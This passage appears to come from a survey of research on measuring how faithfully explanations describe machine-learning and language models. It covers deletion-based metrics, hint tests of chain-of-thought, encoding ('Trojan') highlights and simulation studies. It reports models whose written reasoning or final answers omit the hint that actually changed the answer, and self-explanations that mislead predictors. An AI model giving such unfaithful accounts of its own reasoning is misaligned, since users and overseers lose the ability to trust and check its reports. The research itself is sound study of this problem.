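Keeping only "great acting" leaves the probability at 0.9, so its sufficiency is a perfect 0. Deleting it also leaves the probability at 0.9, because "clever plot" remains, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible here. Deleting "great" and "clever" breaks both phrases and lowers the probability to 0.5, so their comprehensiveness is 0.4. Keeping only those two words also gives 0.5, so their sufficiency is 0.4. "Great" and "clever" therefore score better than "great acting" on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

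Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when a heat-map's scores are used to predict how much the output will change when the input changes.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form to locate the disagreement. The measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The researchers think these differences reflect an ambiguity in the explanations themselves. A highlight could mean that the prediction depended on the marked words or that those words were enough to produce it. If the researchers are right, better measurement won't settle the disagreement, and evaluators have to decide which meaning suits the explanation's purpose.

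A letter to a rejected loan applicant is meant to show where she fell short. Some researchers conclude that this purpose supports comparing her with someone who only just qualified, but doesn't settle how to treat factors that work together.

All eight measures depend only on the model's outputs. If two models always give the same outputs, an explanation will get the same score for both, however differently they work. A description of merge sort would score just as well for a program that uses selection sort. These measures therefore can't show which procedure a model follows. That requires evidence from inside the model, such as the effect of changing its internal parts.

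### Tests with planted answers

When measures disagree, researchers can choose between them by testing them on cases where the more faithful explanation is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. The study used random scores as the unfaithful heat-maps. Using random text in the same way doesn't work for explanations in words, because it isn't a believable explanation of anything.

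Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave language models known reasons for their answers by changing what the models treat as fact. In one example, one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin version but not to the London one. The model assumption fails on this question alone because the two versions give the same answer for different reasons, but they would give different answers if asked to name the capital.

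One study tested seven measures of faithfulness on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of the measures alter the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and check whether the answer changes. They cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots, insert a mistake or reword it. Rewording should not change the answer, but the other edits should affect it if the model relies on what it wrote. Another measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. The last measure inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

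No measure reliably beat the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rewording came closest, scoring significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but it never scored above 0.609. On questions that needed several reasoning steps, no measure did significantly better than chance. On a fact-checking task, replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 for Qwen but 0.280 for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that unnatural inputs cause some of these differences, since a model may react to broken text rather than to the loss of its reasoning.

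Diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure, which makes the results harder to interpret because measures with only two possible scores produce many ties. The dots test scored 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking as a yes-or-no measure, but 0.824 when it used the change in the answer's probability. A score near zero may therefore mean that a measure often gives the explanations equal scores, not that it scores the wrong one higher.

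The planted answers can also be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited models assigned higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanations than to the unfaithful ones. The models usually did so on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy questions. CC-SHAP's best score, 0.939 for Gemma, and its score of only 0.318 for Qwen both came from the analogy questions, so neither is strong evidence of how well CC-SHAP works.

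### Hints and written reasoning

Another approach plants a cause in the question instead of the model. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text, called a chain of thought, as the model's explanation of its own answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

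Deciding what counts as a mention of a hint is difficult. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of twelve models switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. He scored the same texts in three ways. The first method searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge the texts that the patterns missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of cases that each method counted as faithful.

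| Scoring rule | All cases | Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Word patterns and panel | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

Chen and colleagues reported a rate of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, though with a different set-up. The choice of rule also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve using the patterns and panel but seventh using Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

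The rules disagreed most about texts that mention the professor's suggestion, analyse the problem and then report reaching the same answer. The word patterns count these texts as faithful because the hint appears, while Claude counts them as unfaithful because they present the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a text that presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence is misleading, even though it mentions the professor. The looser rule may be enough for someone who only wants to know that a hint was present.

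Results also depend on which text researchers score. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), used keywords to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final answer in only 28.6%. A user who sees only the final answer would usually have no sign of the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

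### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

A hint test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A network's calculation involves a huge number of steps, so any explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave things out.

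One study of three fairly small models reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of the reasoning texts counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those texts with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases. They also trained models to forget single steps of their reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases they could test.

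In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava separated the influence of the hint from that of the reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the original question with no hint. The hinted answer still became more probable. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not just made up afterwards to justify the answer.

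These results show that the written reasoning affects the answer, but they don't show that it gives the true reasons. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A, and that argument then leads it to choose A. The argument has influenced the answer, and replacing it with dots might well change the answer, but a reader would still think that only the argument mattered, and not the hint.

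Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several answers would mention the hint. With sixteen attempts, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B when the hint came from the professor, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It hardly rose for hints hidden in the question's formatting. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, and argue that if mentions were just luck, the chance would grow similarly for every type of hint.

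This argument isn't convincing by itself. If a model mentions a hint in 13% of its texts, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.87^16, or 0.89. If it mentions a hint in 0.2% of them, the chance is only 0.03. Different rates of mention could produce both results without any difference in how the models use the hints. A person who reads a single explanation also gets no benefit from the other fifteen. The language model that judged whether texts mentioned a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their tests with dots and forgetting on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held.

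Whether an omission makes an explanation wrong depends on what the reader is entitled to infer from the explanation. Highlight B is true if it means only that "streaming" counted, but false if it means that nothing else did. Omissions are harder to defend in written reasoning, because it looks like a complete path from the question to the answer. It can skip a step of arithmetic with little harm, but if it doesn't mention the professor, it may hide the only reason the answer changed.

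American credit rules make a similar distinction. A lender's refusal letter may leave out minor factors and doesn't have to say how each factor hurt the applicant. But the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues cite forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, so a letter could break the rule even if everything in it were true.

### Whether perfect faithfulness is possible

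Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers waste effort by showing, one method at a time, that explanations aren't perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. They conclude "by the pigeonhole principle" (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two) that the explanation and the reasoning must differ on some inputs. Critics who look hard enough will therefore always find a counterexample.

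The argument works well for explanations that must give an output for every input. Three words can be present or absent in eight combinations, and there are 2^8, or 256, ways to label those combinations positive or negative. A weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce only 104 of them. For example, it can't reproduce a classifier that outputs "positive" when exactly one of "superb" and "dull" is present, so a weighted sum used as a stand-in for that classifier will get some outputs wrong.

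An explanation that loses information is always incomplete, but it is false only if it also has to cover the cases it can't describe. For example, if a model classifies every review containing "streaming" as positive, a statement of that rule is true even though it leaves out all other reviews. The pigeonhole principle requires some different calculations to share an explanation, but the explanation can be true of both. Jacovi and Goldberg may still be right in practice, since short statements that are always true of a large network are hard to find and may not be very informative.

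### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, instead of asking whether it is faithful, and to say when it is faithful enough for practical use. They suggest grading a method separately for each model and task, since it might work well for film reviews and badly for answering questions. They also suggest grading it for particular kinds of input, or even single inputs.

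Suppose a method for explaining the film-review classifier always highlights the word of praise. It is right when "superb" is the only one of the three listed words in the review, but when "streaming" also appears, it highlights the less important word. Grading the method separately on each kind of review would show people when they could use it, whereas a test that allows no counterexamples would reject it entirely.

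Comprehensiveness and sufficiency already score each input, and researchers have since developed graded scores for written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active inside a model both when it writes its reasoning and when it predicts the answer. It removes those concepts from the prediction and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence that the reasoning and the answer depend on the same concepts, while a fall near zero may mean that the model is rationalising. Even a large fall doesn't show that the written reasoning describes those concepts correctly.

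Other researchers want to change the models. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe attempts to design models whose explanations are easy to test for faithfulness, and to train models to give more faithful explanations. A model that processed text with missing words throughout its training, for example, would be less likely to change its output after a deletion just because the text was unusual. They warn that researchers could easily take faithfulness for granted in these models, as many did with attention.

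Faithfulness scores are useful only if people know how they were obtained. Young recommends publishing the full scoring instructions and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of one figure. That would prevent some misleading comparisons between models, but a hospital or a lender still wouldn't know whether 69.7% is good enough. None of these scores comes with a standard for judging that, which Jacovi and Goldberg had hoped for.

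## Faithful explanations that people misread

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave the reader with a false belief about it. Jacovi and Goldberg took up this problem soon after publishing their guidelines, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). They call the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete, a criticism that also applies to their earlier definition. Their main evidence comes from a type of model whose highlights seem to be faithful by construction.

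### Models that classify only the highlighted words

Select-predict models have two parts. A selector reads the whole text and highlights some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Because the predictor never receives the other words, a reader would naturally conclude that the highlighted words contain the reason for the output. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the claim that this design ensures the highlighted words were responsible for the classification.

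If this were right, someone disputing a decision could use the highlights to argue that the selector had ignored an important passage, or that the predictor had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage. A developer could use them to work out which of the two parts to repair.

But the selector reads the whole text. Training often rewards the selector and predictor together for correct classifications, so the selector may learn to work out the answer itself and pass it on in code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a simple code in which the selector marks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The predictor could then be highly accurate even though it really had received only punctuation.

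Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way its reader doesn't expect. The code could also be the position or number of the marked words. It could even be the absence of marked words, if the selector marks evidence for only one class and the predictor assigns everything else to the other.

They looked for such codes by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the pattern of the highlight, without the words. For one select-predict model, the classifier predicted 59.7% of decisions correctly on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, where chance is 50%. On AG News, which has four categories of news story, it predicted 41.4% correctly, where chance is 25%. The figures were lower, 52.2% and 35.4%, for FRESH, a version that trains the selector and predictor separately.

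The pattern therefore carries some information about the decision, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the predictor may not be using it. A selector that simply marked the most informative words would also produce a pattern if, for example, negative reviewers tended to give their verdict early.

Comparing the results with chance also overstates what the highlighting adds. In another test, the classifier received only the length of a text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. It still guessed 41.4% of decisions correctly from the complete AG News stories, with no highlighting. With only the highlighted words, it guessed between 43.3% and 47.7%, depending on the model. These gains of two to six points are a better guide.

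Work on other kinds of data gives stronger evidence that selectors can learn codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the label and training rewards short selections, a jointly trained selector does best by marking at most one feature. In pictures of handwritten digits, some selectors marked a black background pixel from which the digit could be predicted more than 90% of the time.

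*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition that covers these cases. An explanation is "encoding" if knowing which inputs it marks helps predict the label beyond what the marked values do. Suppose the inputs are three fair coin tosses, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. With 90% probability, the label copies *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. An explanation method marks *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never marks *c*.

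Someone who knows only that a = 1 should put the probability that the label is 1 at 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows that the method marked a can infer that c = 1, even though the explanation leaves out c, and should raise the probability to 0.9. ROAR, the procedure that removes features and retrains the model, gives this explanation the best possible score because the two remaining coins don't help predict the label.

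Puli and colleagues found the same fault in highlights that the language model Llama 3 produced for its own answers. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, such as "resplendent" and "hollow". A second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked for all the words Llama had relied on, but in more than 70% of cases it highlighted the adjective that applied to the film and not the sentence that determined which one applied.

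### Decisions made before the highlight

A highlight can mislead without containing any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is disappointingly short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would change the output to positive. But developers have also trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but sends the predictor the word "disappointed", which leads to the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

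A reader would think that the model just gave too much weight to "disappointed". This is true of the predictor, which received only that word, but it leaves out what caused the decision.

Long texts give the selector more freedom. In another of their examples, a mixed review of a book holder is classified as positive, and the highlight is the single word "nice". Almost any classifier would call "nice" positive, so the selector effectively made the decision when it picked that word from a review full of praise and complaints. A buyer could not tell from the highlight whether the product's sturdiness had counted.

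### True causes and the reader's interpretation

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a gap between two ways people explain behaviour, causal attribution, which identifies the chain of causes that produced it, and social attribution, which reads intentions into it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a social science survey they draw on, cites a 1944 experiment in which people attributed beliefs and desires to simple moving shapes. Readers of a highlight may similarly imagine that somebody marked the text for a purpose.

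"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" proposes aligned faithfulness, which adds a condition to faithfulness. An explanation must accurately report causes, and the model must also behave the way people will infer from the explanation.

Readers are likely to take a highlight as either a summary or evidence. A summary contains everything that informed the decision, and someone chose it before knowing what the decision would be. Evidence supports the decision, though other words may also have contributed to it. Select-predict models guarantee neither, because the selector may already have determined the answer when it chooses the highlight. The highlight therefore need not be a neutral summary, and its words need not be evidence that influenced the selector's answer.

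Explanation B correctly highlights "streaming" as evidence the classifier used, but it misleads a reader who treats it as a summary and concludes that only "streaming" counts. She will expect "A superb film" and "A dull film" to get the same output, since neither contains "streaming", but the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.119 of being positive.

### The ethical objection to plausibility

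Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea of preventing such misreadings by requiring explanations to be plausible, which would rule out unconvincing ones such as a highlighted comma. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other purposes. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation, whereas someone who asks how a model reached a decision wants to understand it, whether or not it was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a faithful explanation of a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and a merely plausible one to a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

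A model that classifies reviews has no intention to deceive, so the comparison with lying fits its developers better. If they reward a selector for marking the words people would mark, the training favors leaving "Iran" unmarked even if that word influenced the output. The objection is weaker against developers who first find out what influenced the output and then look for a clear way to present it.

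### Predicting first and highlighting afterwards

In Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, predict-select-verify, the predictor classifies the full text before the selector marks any words. A final check confirms that the predictor gives the same output for the marked words alone. The highlight can no longer cause the decision, so it can serve as evidence for it. The model also keeps its accuracy. On SST-2, three select-predict models made 3%, 23% and 90% more errors than comparable models that read the full text.

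For "A superb film, now streaming", explanations A and B both pass the check, so the procedure can't distinguish between them. "Film" fails because it leaves the probability at one half.

The check can also pass an uninformative explanation. The classifier calls "A dull film" negative, but it also calls "film" alone negative, because it outputs "positive" only when the score is above one half. "Film" therefore passes as evidence for a negative review. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves that checks of this kind can be vacuous. For example, if a model classifies networks by whether they contain a loop, any single point passes as an explanation of "no loop", because removing parts of a network never creates a loop.

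A stricter check would require every text containing the highlight to get the same output. That is often impossible, since "great" is positive and "not great" is negative. Weinbauer and colleagues found that 21% of the entries in SST-2 are contained in another entry with the opposite label, partly because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences.

Predict-select-verify would not necessarily expose the reliance on "Iran" either. If the predictor classifies the full review as negative because of "Iran" but also classifies the word "disappointed" alone as negative, then "disappointed" passes verification. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that the selector can't have caused the decision, but the reader still doesn't learn what did. She can avoid being misled only if she knows that the evidence may be incomplete.

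Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, agree about what is wrong with select-predict but prefer highlights chosen before the prediction, by a selector that people can understand. They show that existing selectors are far from understandable. When they replaced one word with a close synonym and the output stayed the same, the highlight still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. Graduate students who had seen ten examples tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as guessing would produce.

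Zheng and colleagues also raise the familiar objection to running a predictor on text with most of its words hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipated this objection by using BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and training it further on randomly highlighted texts. Their procedure requires less of the selector, but it doesn't explain how the predictor reaches its decision.

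### Highlights that answer "why this rather than that?"

Many highlights can pass the check, so the selector needs a way to choose a helpful one. Jacovi and Goldberg borrow the idea that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

Their contrastive highlights work as follows:

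1. The user sees the model's output and names another output that she expected.
2. She marks the words that she thinks support her answer, and the model classifies those words alone.
3. If the model doesn't give her answer, she learns that it doesn't treat those words as she does.
4. If it does, a search finds the smallest set of further words that brings back the original output.

Suppose she expects the film-review classifier to call "A dull film, now streaming" negative, and marks "dull". The classifier also outputs negative for "dull" alone. The search then adds "streaming", which raises the sum from −2 to 1 and makes the output positive. From the two words together, she learns that the classifier counted "dull" as negative, as she did, but that "streaming" outweighed it. She could not have learned this from either word alone.

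An automatic version starts from the longest highlight that produces the expected output. Jacovi and Goldberg tried it on a business story about faulty Siemens phones that a model had misclassified as science and technology. The model classified the story correctly without its headline, but adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to produce the mistake. This is useful to a developer, though searching through every possible highlight quickly becomes impractical for long texts.

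### Whether human judgement returns

The 2020 guidelines ruled out asking people to judge explanations. Under the revision, researchers instead ask people how they interpret an explanation, because nobody can tell whether it is aligned without knowing this. Readers can report what they took a highlight to mean without knowing how the model works, and researchers can then test whether that meaning is true of the model.

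*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) makes this division explicit by separating the evidence taken from a model, such as its attention weights, from the interpretation that somebody gives it. Only the interpretation can have aligned faithfulness, since the numbers have no meaning by themselves. In these terms, the mark on "streaming" is evidence, and "only this word counts" is a false interpretation of it.

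Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed likely interpretations themselves, but they later helped to study actual readers, and the results make alignment look harder to achieve. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people sentences in which a deeper red meant that a word was more important to the model. The colours were random, and participants rated the importance of one word from 1 to 7. Colour had by far the largest effect, but longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, as did words with strong positive or negative meanings. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

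Bar charts removed the effect of word length, so better presentation can help. But a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that how important a word seems also depends on how the words next to it are marked. So people can misread even a plain statement that a word was important.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, including Goldberg, move further from the original position in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022). They count an explanation as successful if a sufficient search of the model's further behaviour finds nothing that contradicts the picture the reader formed from the explanation. Faithfulness becomes "useful but not necessary". Contradictions are also part of the process, since someone who misreads explanation B can try "A superb film" and "A dull film", see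 different outputs, and correct her picture.

This standard is easier to test than faithfulness, but it again allows some false explanations. For example, a selection sort's outputs are always consistent with the false claim that it works by merging. Jacovi and Goldberg had themselves warned in 2021 that measuring how well people can simulate a model's decisions would not necessarily detect a dominant selector.

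## Whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. In a simulation test, an observer reads an explanation and predicts the model's output. The experimenters then compare the prediction with the actual output, so they can test the explanation without knowing the correct one.

Forward simulation, one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, asks people to predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. Their counterfactual test asked people how to change an input to get a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) replaced that task with one that is easier to run at scale. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output. Most later researchers have done the same.

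Forward simulation can be too easy because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, displays the predicted probability next to its weights, so a participant can read off the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations of the model's outputs for some inputs and asked them to predict its outputs for others.

Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model "simulatable" if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Lipton used the word differently, requiring that a person could work through the model's whole calculation. Someone able to do that may still predict the model badly, because they may guess instead of doing the calculation.

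### Gain and normalised gain

People can often predict a model fairly well without an explanation, so researchers subtract what they would have got right anyway:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If accuracy without the explanation is already high, there is little room for improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

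normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For example, other models predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time without its self-explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the normalised gain is about 0.35. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. If observers are right 98% of the time without explanations, one more percentage point raises the normalised gain by 0.5.

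The film-review classifier shows how much the choice of test inputs matters. Three readers know that it labeled "A superb film, now streaming" positive. The first has seen explanation A, which marks "superb", and expects "positive" only when that word is present. The second has seen explanation B, which marks "streaming", and expects "positive" only when that word is present. The third has seen no explanation but assumes that the praise led to the label, so she makes the same predictions as the first reader.

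| New review | Classifier's output | Reader of A | Reader of B | Reader without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull, streaming" | positive | wrong | right | wrong |
| "Superb, in cinemas" | positive | right | wrong | right |
| "Dull, in cinemas" | negative | right | right | right |
| "Short, streaming" | positive | wrong | right | wrong |

Whether B looks helpful, useless or harmful depends on the experimenters' choice of one review. On the first three reviews, every reader gets two right, so neither explanation has any gain. With the fourth included, the reader of B gets three out of four right and the others get two, so B's gain is 0.25 and its normalised gain is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If the fourth review had been "Superb but short, in cinemas", the reader of B would have got two right and the others three, and B's normalised gain would have been −1.

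They could instead test all seven combinations of the three words other than the one in the original review. The reader of B gets six right and the others get four, which gives B a normalised gain of 2/3. But this score gives reviews that are both "superb" and "dull" the same weight as any others, although hardly anyone writes them. It is also no use to an editor who handles only cinema releases, because on reviews without "streaming" the reader of B does no better than the reader with no explanation.

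Explanation A has no gain on any set of reviews, because it confirms what the third reader already assumed. The score therefore depends on the observer's expectations as well as on the explanation, and even a true explanation scores zero if it matches those expectations.

Experimenters also have to decide whether observers may say that they can't tell. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, allow this. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader can infer that it will say penguins can fly, but not what it will say about bats. They define an explanation's precision as the share of cases the reader gets right, counting only those where she can infer an answer. If the readers of A and B answer only when they see the marked word, then on the four reviews in the table A's reader answers once and B's reader twice. All three answers are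 right, so A and B both have perfect precision. To avoid rewarding explanations that let readers infer very little, Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is higher when the cases an explanation covers are more varied. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem by making people answer every time.

### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tried to predict the outputs of networks that classified film reviews or estimated whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied sixteen examples of a network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for edited versions of inputs, before and after seeing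 explanations for the originals. The researchers chose inputs so that the network was wrong half the time, so nobody could succeed just by giving the true answer.

Only two of the results were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. Combining four kinds of explanation had no clear effect. The two clear results are fairly weak evidence, because the paper makes twenty comparisons, and we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Participants in the forward test also saw the examples a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the explanations.

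In one of the failures, the network classified the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor looks for a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same, and it gave the presence of the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence had "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Anchor's rule might have been correct, but it didn't apply to a sentence without "bittersweet".

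Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the network produced an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the network's outputs better when they rated an explanation higher. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep people's opinions of explanations out of tests of faithfulness.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up either two weighted features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the weights, and others saw only the model's prices. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in people's behavior had to come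 from how the model was presented.

Participants guessed the model's price for an apartment before seeing it. Those shown the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, and those shown all eight weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, behind even people who had only seen examples of the model's prices. The eight weights were a complete and true account of how the model worked, and the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone could do the eight multiplications and add up the results in a few minutes. Participants presumably estimated instead, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail overwhelmed them.

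Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it either. Participants who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the prices from the eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. In the final experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note drew attention to the strange layout.

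### Language models as explainers and predictors

Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4's answer was that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but its answer was the opposite. The explanations had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and the more plausible ones were no more precise. It is hard to tell how good 80% is, because the researchers didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations.

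*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes this baseline. Eighteen models answered questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. For most of the questions, the researchers found another case in the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Using existing cases avoids the odd inputs that automatic text editing can produce. Five predictor models tried to predict the original model's answer to the second case in each of 7,000 pairs.

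The normalised gain ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. It varied even more between topics, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30%, meaning the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. All five could already have been wrong beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to help rather than misled them. Some wrong predictions are also unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with the actual figure of 36%.

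*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people as well as models, and altered the questions in different ways. Explanations improved the human participants' accuracy by two points overall, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their accuracy fell by two points on follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5 and rose by six on those that added background facts. There were only 100 predictions of each type, so a few answers could account for these differences. One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not affect its answer.

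Two language models did the same task on a larger set of explanations. The weaker one gained about 30 points and the stronger one about 15. Part of the gain may come from the models being more willing to guess when they had an explanation. They first decided whether they could infer an answer, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, worse than random guessing, which suggests that declining to guess counted as a mistake. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a model is poor evidence that people would benefit.

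Stronger predictors also gained less in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalising narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, with normalised gains of 34% and 23%. Published gains therefore can't be compared unless they were measured with the same predictors.

The gain can disappear on messier tasks. Karvonen and colleagues looked at unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, such as the mistake about randomNum. Predictors had to say whether an edit to the prompt would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The researchers had already found the answer by making the edit and sampling the model's responses repeatedly. Self-explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors. After training on the findings of earlier investigations, the Qwen models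 wrote explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. These explanations included specific, confident claims about what would change the models' behaviour, which were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have been positive because of the task, since a classification based on a few listed features is probably easier to explain than a strange response to a long prompt.

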